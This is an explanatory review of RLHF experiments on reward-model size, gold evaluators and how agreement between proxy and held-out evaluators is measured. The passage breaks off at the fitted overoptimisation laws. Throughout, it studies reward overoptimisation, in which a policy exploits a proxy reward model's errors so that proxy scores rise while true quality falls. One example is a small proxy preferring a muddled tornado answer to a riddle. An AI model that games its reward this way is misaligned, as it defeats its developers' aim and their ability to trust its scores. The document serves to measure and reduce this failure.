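# Reward-Model Size and Agreement with Held-Out Evaluators in RLHF Experiments

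## Reward models, gold evaluators and training against a proxy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which people recognise when comparing two texts but find hard to define as a rule. Since people can't judge every response the model produces during training, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a sample of human judgments and use its scores for the rest. The outcome depends on how closely those scores match the judgments people would have made. Researchers disagree about whether larger reward models match them more closely, and about whether the remaining error can become small enough not to matter.

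Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method from early experiments on control problems to the release of ChatGPT, which made it widely known. The method is now one stage of post-training, which turns a model built to continue text into a usable assistant.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The procedure starts from a language model that already follows instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning this model is the policy: for any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the steps that most later work follows, using a policy that summarises Reddit posts:

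1. They sampled pairs of summaries of the same post, from the policy and from other sources, and had labellers pick the better of each pair. The dataset they released holds 64,832 such comparisons.
2. They fitted a reward model to predict the labellers' choices.
3. They trained the policy against the reward model. The policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and an update rule made high-scoring summaries more probable.

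Developers can then sample new pairs from the improved policy and repeat the process. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this roughly every week for a conversational assistant. Their crowdworkers saw two candidate replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one or, when their task was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that labellers compare responses because most people can choose between two answers far more easily than they can write an ideal one.

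### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison records only which response won, while most update rules need a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

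Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that it assigns to the choice the labeller actually made:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) ]

If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if it scores the chosen response 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Minimizing the average loss over many pairs trains the model to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. As Lambert notes, only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A raw score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own, and researchers have to put two reward models' scores on a common scale before comparing them.

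### Scalar and generative reward models

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. For a scalar reward model, they add a small linear layer that converts the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. A generative reward model keeps the language model's text output and uses it to give the evaluation.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, use generative reward models. Their models take a prompt with two responses and output "A" or "B", either immediately (Answer-Only) or after a written chain of reasoning (Thinking). This output ranks the two responses but doesn't score either one. It can also depend on which response comes first, so during policy training they run the model on both orders and drop the pair if the two outputs favor different responses.

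In this literature, the "size" of a reward model is its parameter count, the number of adjustable weights it contains. Experimenters also vary the amount of preference data and the length of training, but these are not part of a model's size.

### Why experimenters use gold evaluators

During policy training, the reward model is a proxy for the real judgment of response quality. The update rule uses only the reward model's scores, and the policy can raise them by producing better responses or responses that the reward model overrates. Distinguishing between the two requires applying the real judgment to the policy's responses at many points in training and for many different reward models.

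Human labels are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain why in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: an accurate estimate of a preference probability takes many labels, the effects are small, and fitting a trend takes many measurements. For illustration, with 2,500 comparisons the standard error of a win rate near 50% is one percentage point, which is barely precise enough to tell 52% from an even split. At that precision, evaluating twenty checkpoints for each of ten reward models would take 500,000 labels, several times the whole dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released. People also disagree with one another. In the summarisation project, labellers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, and the researchers matched each other 73% of the time.

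Gao and colleagues instead replaced the labellers with a model. They took a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold evaluator, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held out a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold evaluator. The optimisation never used the gold scores, and each new measurement required only computing time.

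Later experiments use the same design with different models and data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In some runs they imitate human inconsistency by sampling each label according to its Bradley-Terry probability, which reverses about a third of the labels. Raychev and colleagues trained a generative gold evaluator of 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. They then used it to label data for proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

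A gold evaluator is one kind of held-out evaluator, whose scores are used to evaluate the policy but never to train it. Bai and colleagues used another kind. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with the other. Neither model labelled data for the other. If the policy exploits a quirk that only one model learned, their scores diverge, but comparing the scores doesn't reveal a mistake that both models learned from the same sort of human data.

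The gold design has its own weakness, since the gold evaluator is also a learned model. Raychev and colleagues' evaluator agrees with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, and they present their main results as conditional on it. A rising gold score therefore shows that the policy is moving towards what that evaluator prefers, but not necessarily towards what people would prefer.

The design does provide a clear definition of failure. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Training has not reached this stage while the gold score is still rising, even if more slowly than the proxy score, because the policy is still improving according to the gold evaluator.

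### KL divergence and misspecification

Experimenters need a measure of how hard they have optimised, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the policy it started from. Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the starting one. The KL divergence is the average, over responses y that the trained policy writes to prompts x, of

log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)

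KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and is zero for identical policies. If training restricts a policy to a set of responses that together made up one-sixteenth of its earlier output, without changing their relative frequencies, the divergence from the earlier policy is log 16, or about 2.77 nats.

Many developers also build the KL divergence into training, by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one type of response, and it keeps the policy's responses near those that the reward model saw in its own training. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence has an exact form:

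π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by an exponential function of the reward.

In this formula, if the proxy overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, Z(x) cancels the error and the policy does not change. If it overrates a single response by β, that response becomes about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others. Doubling all the scores preserves their order but has the same effect as halving β, so the policy concentrates more on high-scoring responses. Misspecification therefore means any difference between proxy and gold rewards that changes how responses are ranked or weighted. Ranking agreement, the share of response pairs that proxy and gold put in the same order, does not detect differences that change only the weighting.

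### Best-of-n and the update rules

The simplest way to optimise against a proxy leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the proxy scores them all, and the experimenter keeps the highest scorer. This amounts to using a new policy, whose KL divergence from the old one is known exactly, provided no two responses tie:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

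Let u be a response's rank by proxy score among everything the policy might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single sample, u is uniform, while for the best of n it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log-ratio of these densities is log n + (n−1)·log u. Under the best-of-n density, log u averages −1/n, so the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence, is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16 this is about 1.84 nats, less than the 2.77 nats of a policy confined to its top sixteenth, because sixteen samples sometimes include nothing that good. Larger divergences require many more samples. Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 per prompt to reach about 10 nats.

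Training proper changes the weights, through an update rule. Four of them recur in the experiments.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy and raises the probability of those that score above the prediction of a second network, the value function. It also limits how much any one update can change the probabilities.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of responses that scored above the mean and lowers it for those below, without needing a value function.

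Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for π* so that the score of a response is β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on those scores. Offline DPO uses the same set of labelled pairs throughout training, even as the policy changes.

Online DPO applies the same loss to new pairs of responses from the current policy, using a proxy reward model to select the preferred response in each pair. The proxy therefore scores responses that may differ more and more from those it was trained on.

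### Three positions on size

Researchers working with gold evaluators have taken three positions. The first, which goes back to Gao and colleagues, is that larger reward models agree more with the gold evaluator and withstand more optimisation before the gold score falls. The second is that the preference data and the kind of task set the limit. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, derive a ceiling on gold reward that rises with the number of comparisons and the permitted KL divergence and has no term for the proxy's size. The third, held by Raychev and colleagues among others, is that a reward model's agreement with the gold evaluator on a fixed test set does not predict how good a policy it will train.

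## How agreement with a held-out evaluator is measured

The three positions concern how closely a proxy agrees with a gold evaluator, which researchers measure in several ways. Two proxies can score the same on one measure and differ widely on another. The most common measures use a fixed set of responses collected before policy training begins, while others track agreement as the policy changes.

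### Ranking accuracy and Kendall's tau

Most tests of a reward model report its ranking accuracy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, define it for examples that each contain a prompt, one preferred response and one or more rejected ones. The preferred response has a higher gold score than every rejected one, and the proxy gets the example right if its own scores show the same:

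accuracy = share of examples in which r(preferred) > highest r(rejected)

With one rejected response per example, the measure is the ranking agreement defined earlier, and random scores get 50%. With three rejected responses, the proxy has to score the best response above the other three, and random scores get 25%. A result of 70% is therefore much more impressive with three rejected responses than with one.

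Pairwise accuracy can't be converted exactly into accuracy at picking the preferred response out of four. Cubing a pairwise accuracy of 83.2% gives 57.6%, but this assumes that the three comparisons in an example are independent. They all involve the same preferred response, so a proxy that underrates it will tend to get several of them wrong together. For random scores, cubing 50% gives 12.5%, half the true figure of 25%.

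Ranking accuracy is popular partly because it needs only preference labels, as Shang and colleagues point out. It doesn't require true scores, so the same calculation works for human labels, gold labels and generative reward models that output only a verdict.

Some researchers report Kendall's tau instead. It is the number of pairs that two evaluators put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties,

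tau = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1

Tau is 1 for identical orders, 0 at chance level and −1 for reversed orders. Without ties, it adds no information to pairwise accuracy, and an accuracy of 83.2% gives a tau of 0.664. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator of tau but counts as an error under the strict inequality above.

### Sampling error

The figure of 83.2% comes from Raychev and colleagues, who tested a reward model of 4 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of stories labelled by their gold evaluator. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is

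√(0.832 × 0.168 / 1000) = 0.0118

The 95% interval runs from 80.9% to 85.5%, which is 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.3 percentage points, on either side of the estimate. Halving its width would require 4,000 pairs.

Pairs that share a prompt or a response provide less information than the same number of independent pairs. Running a generative reward model on both orders of 1,000 pairs produces 2,000 verdicts from only 1,000 pairs. The confidence interval for agreement doesn't include variation between training runs, so the agreement rate of a second proxy trained on the same data could fall outside it.

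Comparing two proxies on the same test set takes a different calculation, because only the pairs on which exactly one proxy is right affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose one proxy scores 85% and another 83% on the same 1,000 pairs. If the first alone is right on 40 pairs and the second alone on 20, the 2-point difference has a margin of about 1.5 points. If those counts are 110 and 90, the margin is about 2.8 points, and the difference could easily be chance. Readers can't tell which case applies when researchers publish only the two accuracies.

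### Errors that accuracy counts alike

Ranking accuracy gives every misordered pair the same weight. Suppose four responses to a prompt, A, B, C and D, have gold scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If one proxy swaps only C and D, and another swaps only A and B, each gets five of the six pairs right, for an accuracy of 83% and a Kendall's tau of 0.67.

We can use each proxy for best-of-n sampling, drawing the n responses at random from these four without repeats. The table gives the average gold score of the response each proxy ranks highest. It includes a third proxy, which ranks A first but reverses the order of the other three.

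| Order, best first | Pairs correct | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D (gold) | 6 of 6 | 1.50 | 2.33 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| A B D C | 5 of 6 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| B A C D | 5 of 6 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| A D C B | 3 of 6 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 3.00 |

At n = 2, the two proxies with equal accuracy do equally well. At n = 4, the proxy that swaps C and D returns A, while the one that swaps A and B incorrectly returns B. The third proxy also returns A, even though it orders pairs no better than chance. With stronger selection, errors at the top of the ranking matter more and errors at the bottom matter less.

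The row for B A C D also shows overoptimisation on a small scale. Its gold score rises to 2.25 at n = 3 and falls to 2 at n = 4, while the proxy's own score keeps rising.

A test with three rejected responses would separate the two proxies, since only the one that swaps C and D scores A above all the others. It still wouldn't measure how much gold score an error loses. If A had a gold score of 2.1 instead of 3, returning B would lose only 0.1 rather than 1. Shang and colleagues propose versions of ranking accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm to training.

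### Validation loss and calibration

Validation loss is the average Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons held out from training. It depends on both the size and the sign of the gap between two responses' scores. A proxy that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

Two proxies can both get 83.2% of pairs right and still have different losses. If the first always scores the two responses 1.6 points apart, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 83.2%, its loss is 0.45. If the second always scores them 5 points apart, which corresponds to more than 99%, its loss is 0.85. This is worse than the loss of a proxy that always gives both responses the same score, because confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

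The first proxy in this example is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Calibrating a proxy takes some work in gold experiments. Gao and colleagues labelled each pair only by which response had the higher gold score, so the labels didn't record the size of the gap. A gap of 0.2 implies a preference probability of only 55%, but it produced the same label as a gap of 5.

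After the experiments, Gao and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on a comparable scale. They multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant chosen to minimise the loss on validation pairs labelled with the gold evaluator's probabilities. They also shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. These steps don't change the order of any responses, so best-of-n picks the same response as before. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the scores also affects the trained policy, but they set the penalty to zero in most of their runs.

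### Following the gold score during optimisation

Experimenters usually plot the average gold score against the KL divergence from the starting policy to see how the gold score changes as the policy improves against the proxy. If they have put both scores on a common scale, they plot the proxy score on the same axes.

KL divergence is a reasonable horizontal axis for a single optimisation method, but not for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar result. They point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy score or the held-out score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour considerably while adding little divergence. They suggest using the proxy score as the axis instead, since the optimisation directly increases it.

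#### The best-of-n estimator

Measuring best-of-n for many values of n would be wasteful if each value required fresh samples. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both avoid this with an estimator that Nakano and colleagues published in 2021. The experimenter samples N responses to a prompt once and sorts them by proxy score, from lowest to highest. The response in position i wins a random subset of size n if the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. The estimate of the best-of-n gold score is therefore

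sum over i of [ C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n) ] × gold score of response i

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula averages over every possible subset, so it is less noisy than drawing a few subsets at random. It is also unbiased: over repeated samples of N responses, its average equals the true best-of-n score. The table above uses it with N = 4. For n = 3 the weights are 0, 0, 1/4 and 3/4.

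Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts and used values of n up to 8,192, which corresponds to about 8 nats. Estimates become noisier as n approaches the maximum. At the maximum there is only one subset, so each prompt contributes the gold score of a single response.

#### Peak gold score

A single number is often more convenient than a curve. Aouad and colleagues use the peak gold score, which is the highest average gain over the values of n they tried. They measure gain from the average gold score at n = 1, in units of a fixed gold standard deviation. In the four-response example, the proxy that swaps A and B has a peak gold score of 0.75, at n = 3.

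Finding the peak requires the gold evaluator, so the peak score is what a developer could achieve by stopping training at exactly the right moment. When the curve is noisy, the peak also tends to overstate the policy's true score, because high points are more likely where chance errors were favourable. Raychev and colleagues report the average of each run's five best checkpoints alongside the single best, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Neither figure measures how far the score falls if training continues.

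#### The proxy-gold gap

The proxy-gold gap is the difference between the proxy score and the gold score at the same point in optimisation. Gao and colleagues treat it as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. If the proxy that swaps A and B gives its four responses scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gap grows from 0.17 at n = 2 to 0.50 at n = 3 and 1.00 at n = 4.

A growing gap doesn't have to mean that the policy is getting worse. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then favours lucky noise as well as quality, and the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

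Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

In this model, a pairwise accuracy of 83.2% corresponds to a fraction of about three quarters. The gap keeps widening, but the gold score never falls. For it to fall, the proxy would have to make another kind of error, such as consistently overrating a type of response.

Averages can also hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on optimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, therefore compare the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. They repeat the cycle of labelling, reward-model training and policy training four times. Every 300 steps of policy training, they use both models to score the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions. They then standardise the scores and compute the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is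 zero when they are identical.

This distance detects differences in the upper tail that equal averages would hide, but it doesn't measure whether the two models give high scores to the same responses. If every proxy in the four-response example used the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 in its own order, the distance would be zero for all of them, and even for a proxy that ranked the responses backwards.

### Elo ratings

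Generative reward models give no scores to average, so Raychev and colleagues rated the policy much as chess organisers rate players. They saved its responses to a fixed set of prompts every 10 training steps, had an evaluator judge pairs of responses from different checkpoints, and fitted an Elo rating R to each checkpoint:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ri − Rj)/400))

Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. Only the differences between ratings affect these win rates, so the researchers fixed one reference rating at zero.

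Ratings were fitted separately to the gold evaluator's verdicts and to each proxy's. Two evaluators can produce equal ratings without agreeing on individual verdicts. Suppose an early and a late checkpoint each answer 100 prompts, and each evaluator prefers the late checkpoint's answer on 64 of them. Both sets of ratings then put the late checkpoint about 100 points ahead. If the 64 prompts are the same for both evaluators, they agree on every verdict. If the prompts overlap as little as possible, both evaluators prefer the late checkpoint on only 28 prompts and never both prefer the early one, so they agree on 28 of the 100 verdicts.

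Unequal ratings from two evaluators are also hard to interpret, because an evaluator with more consistent preferences produces more lopsided results and therefore a wider spread of ratings, even when both evaluators rank the checkpoints in the same order. Raychev and colleagues therefore compare ratings only within a single fit. Trends can still be compared across fits. If a policy's rating rises in the proxy's fit and falls in the gold evaluator's, the policy is overoptimising, even if the two fits use different scales.

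### Static and on-policy agreement

Static agreement is ranking agreement on a fixed set of pairs that the experimenter collected before policy training. On-policy agreement uses pairs of responses sampled from the policy during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measures it every 50 training steps by having the proxy and the gold evaluator rank the same newly sampled responses.

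Static and on-policy agreement can differ even if the proxy never changes. In the four-response example, both proxies with one swapped pair have a static agreement of 83%. If training leads the policy to write only A and B, on-policy agreement rises to 100% for the proxy that swaps C and D and falls to zero for the proxy that swaps A and B.

Real policies also write responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores may be less reliable on them. On-policy agreement can therefore fall because the proxy is less accurate on unfamiliar responses, or because the policy's responses have become so similar in quality that they are hard for any evaluator to rank. Recording the gold score gaps along with the agreement would help separate these causes, since the gaps shrink when responses become similar in quality.

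Static test sets can also be unusually easy. Raychev and colleagues took their pairs from LitBench, a collection of Reddit stories written to the same prompts. Its creators filtered the pairs by vote margin, engagement, posting time and length, which removes many close calls. People also wrote these stories, whereas the policy's responses come from a language model. Agreement of 83% on such pairs and 65% on a policy's own responses would therefore not prove that training had made the proxy less accurate.

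Ono and colleagues record a second on-policy measure that is closer to what their update rule uses. The rule is a variant of GRPO in which the sign of a response's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) determines whether the response's probability rises or falls. The measure is how often the advantage's sign under the proxy differs from its sign under the gold evaluator.

This measure penalises a proxy for putting responses on the wrong side of the average score. With gold scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1.5, so A and B have positive advantages and C and D have negative ones. A proxy that swaps A and B, or C and D, still gets every sign right. A proxy that swaps B and C gets two of the four signs wrong, although its pairwise accuracy is also 83% and it still returns A in best-of-4.

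Measuring on-policy agreement requires saving each response with both evaluators' verdicts on it. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct this agreement from stored results, but their records didn't identify the prompts and responses well enough to match the verdicts reliably. They therefore did not use the percentages, and their evidence about policy training consists of Elo ratings.

### Held-out pairs and held-out evaluators

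Held-out pairs are excluded from the proxy's training data, so testing on them shows whether the proxy generalizes to new responses. The gold evaluator is held out in a different sense, because its scores never train the policy. In all five experiments below, however, it labelled the pairs that trained the proxy.

High agreement therefore means that the proxy has learned to reproduce the judgments of the gold model that labeled its training data, including any mistakes. The gold design is meant to measure this, but it doesn't show that an evaluator with different training would agree with the proxy.

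| Study | Gold evaluator | Proxy parameters | Material for evaluation | Main measures during optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B | 3M–3B | 10,000 held-out pairs for validation loss | Gold and proxy scores against KL |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7B | 70M and 160M | 2,000 unseen instructions | Gold score against KL; distance between score distributions |
| Ono and colleagues | 8B or GPT-4.1 Nano | 1B–3B | Evaluation prompts with reference responses | Win rate against the references; on-policy agreement |
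| Aouad and colleagues | 70B | 0.6B–4B | 128 unseen prompts, 8,192 responses each | Peak gold score in best-of-n |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32B, generative | 0.6B–14B | 1,000 story pairs and their prompts | Elo, fitted separately for gold and proxy |

M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. Where the gold evaluator's size is public, every proxy is smaller than the evaluator it imitates. The largest proxy is half the size of the gold evaluator in Gao and colleagues' experiment and about a seventeenth of its size in Aouad and colleagues'. These designs can't show whether errors would disappear in a proxy as large as its gold evaluator. The largest proxy is about twice the size of the smallest in Wolf and colleagues' study and a thousand times the size of the smallest in Gao and colleagues'.

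Ono and colleagues' design complicates comparisons between small and large proxies because the policy and the gold evaluator change too. They usually gave the policy and the proxy the same number of parameters, and they used the 8-billion-parameter gold evaluator for their smaller models and GPT-4.1 Nano for their larger ones.

In the same study, the researchers also used the gold evaluator to choose the settings for each training method. They picked the settings with the highest win rate according to that evaluator on the evaluation prompts. This can favour settings that happen to score well with that evaluator on those prompts.

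One set of policies was also evaluated with Gemma-3-27B-it, a Google model that had not been used to label training data or choose settings and that comes from a different family than the other models. The proposed method's win rate was 60.0% with the gold evaluator and 43.7% with Gemma, while the standard method's fell from 21.0% to 13.3%. The five methods ranked in the same order under both evaluators. Gemma may score the human-written references higher, so the lower win rates don't by themselves show that the policies had overfitted to the gold evaluator. The unchanged ranking is better evidence that the comparison doesn't depend on one evaluator's preferences.

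Raychev and colleagues used the pairs in the same 1,000 records to measure both the gold evaluator's agreement with Reddit votes and the proxies' agreement with the gold evaluator, and used the prompts in those records to evaluate policies. The gold evaluator was not trained on any of these records, but any peculiarity in them would affect all three measurements.

### What agreement with gold implies about people

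An advantage of using the same pairs for both comparisons is that the results limit how often the proxy can agree with the original labels. Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator matched the Reddit votes on 79% of the 1,000 pairs (disagreeing on 210), and their proxy matched the gold evaluator on 83.2% (disagreeing on 168).

Each pair has only two possible answers. If the proxy disagrees with gold on a pair where gold disagrees with the votes, the proxy must therefore agree with the votes. It disagrees with the votes only where exactly one of the two disagreements occurs. Writing s for the number of pairs on which both occur,

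pairs on which proxy and votes disagree = 210 + 168 − 2s

The smallest possible s is 0, in which case the proxy disagrees with the votes on 378 pairs and agrees on 62.2%. The largest is 168, which occurs when gold disagrees with the votes on every pair where the proxy disagrees with gold. The proxy then disagrees with the votes on 42 pairs and agrees on 95.8%. If the proxy's disagreements with gold are independent of gold's disagreements with the votes, s is about 35 and the proxy agrees with the votes on 69.3% of pairs.

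The disagreements are probably not independent, and the dependence could move s in either direction. Some pairs are close calls on which every evaluator is unreliable, which would push s up. For instance, if all disagreements of both kinds fell at random within the same half of the pairs, s would be about 71 and agreement would be 76.3%. But a proxy trained on gold labels may learn the gold evaluator's systematic mistakes. It would then agree with gold on the pairs that gold gets wrong, which would push s down. Testing the proxy directly against the votes would settle the question with almost no extra work.

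Reddit votes are also an indirect record of preference, since voters didn't necessarily read both stories or compare them. Agreement with votes could therefore differ from agreement with people who read the two stories side by side.

The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so even a perfect model of the group's preferences couldn't always predict one member's choice. If every pair of responses is equally difficult, 73% agreement between two raters means about 84% of raters favour the more popular response, so a model that always picks it would match a single rater about 84% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the same model would match a single rater only 73% of the time.

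By that standard, 79% agreement between a model and human labels could be close to the maximum. The comparison is loose, however, because the 73% figure is for summaries and the votes combine many readers' opinions. The gold evaluator's 79% also applies only to stories written by people. Raychev and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the stories their policies wrote after training, so it is unknown how closely the gold evaluator matches human preferences on those stories.

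## The case that larger reward models agree more and withstand more optimisation

Before anyone used a gold evaluator, researchers compared reward models of different sizes by their agreement with human labels. A larger pretrained language model starts preference training with more knowledge of language and the world, so it should learn more from the same comparisons about what makes one response better than another. It should then rank more held-out pairs correctly, and a policy should be able to train against it for longer before the true quality of the policy's responses falls.

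### Early results with human labels, 2020–2022

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their summary comparisons. Each doubling of model size added about 1.8 percentage points to accuracy on held-out comparisons, and each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points. At those rates, going from the smallest model to the largest would add about 11 points, and going from the smallest dataset to the largest would add about 3. When trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human labeller.

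The researchers also tested reward models of two sizes on material unlike the original comparisons. One test used summaries of news articles, although the models had trained only on Reddit posts. In another, labellers made small edits that improved a summary, and a model passed if it scored the edited version higher. In a third, the researchers swapped the participants' roles in summaries, so that each summary attributed actions to the wrong people.

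| Test | 1.3B model | 6.7B model | Human labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: agreement with labellers | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Small improving edits: edited version ranked higher | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Swapped roles: original ranked higher | 92.9% | 97.2% | not given |

The last row is good evidence that size helps. A summary with swapped roles contains nearly the same words as the original, so a model has to represent who did what to tell them apart, and the larger model made fewer than half as many errors. But size didn't remove every bias. When an improving edit also shortened the summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people.

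Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) extended the range to 52 billion parameters in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They compared models trained to rank pairs of responses with models trained only to imitate the better response. The ranking models did better, and often gained more from size, on data that ranked responses by quality, such as summaries. The two methods performed about equally when responses were either right or wrong, as with computer code.

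They also trained some models on millions of public comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on the target task. When the target task had only 500 pairs, this earlier training helped models above about 1 billion parameters and did little for smaller ones. Larger models were apparently better at applying what they had learned from one kind of preference to another.

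A few months later, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of their own reward models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For comparisons of helpfulness, it reads

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They don't state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, then with 80,000 comparisons the accuracy rises from about 66% for the smallest model to about 72% for the largest, or half a point per doubling of size. In any base, doubling the data adds about twice as much as doubling the model, whereas in the summarisation project doubling the model added more.

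The difference may come from the task or the labels. When Bai and colleagues trained their models on the summarisation data, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and they couldn't describe it with a simple trend. Their crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. Inconsistent labels lower the accuracy any model can reach, which also narrows the measured gap between small and large models. The early work therefore supports a benefit from size but doesn't establish how large it is.

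Bai and colleagues also trained two sets of policies, each covering the same seven sizes. They trained one set against a single 52-billion-parameter reward model, and the other with each policy matched to a reward model of its own size. They then scored both sets with reward models trained on the other half of the human comparisons. The 52-billion-parameter evaluator eventually gave poor scores to policies trained against small reward models. Because both sets contain the same policy sizes, this is a fair test of reward-model size. But the evaluator was the same size as the largest reward model used in training, and probably had the same pretraining, so it may have shared more mistakes with that model than with the smaller ones.

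Larger reward models were also less sensitive to training choices. Giving the harmlessness data ten times its usual weight raised the error rate on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

### Gao and colleagues' size sweep

Gao and colleagues could study size more precisely because their gold evaluator scored as many responses as they needed. They held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the proxy's size, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies, but left them out because they ranked pairs barely better than chance and didn't fit the trend. The results therefore apply to proxies large enough to learn the task.

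Optimising against each proxy first raised and then lowered the gold score, both with best-of-n sampling and with PPO (without a KL penalty). The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies.

One of their examples shows what goes wrong with a small proxy, in this case one with 12 million parameters. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score is "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is a muddled description of a tornado. Its proxy score is 0.90, compared with 0.23 for "A sponge", but its gold score is −0.34. The best of 30,000 is a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

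#### The fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plot gold scores against the square root of the KL divergence, which they call d:

d = √KL

Bai and colleagues justify using the square root of KL divergence. KL divergence is at its minimum when training starts, so a small change to the policy raises it in proportion to the square of the change. The reward is not at a minimum or maximum at that point, so it changes in proportion to the change itself. Reward should therefore grow roughly linearly with d, at least early in training.

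Two formulas fitted the average gold scores, measured as gains over the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d · (a − b·log d)

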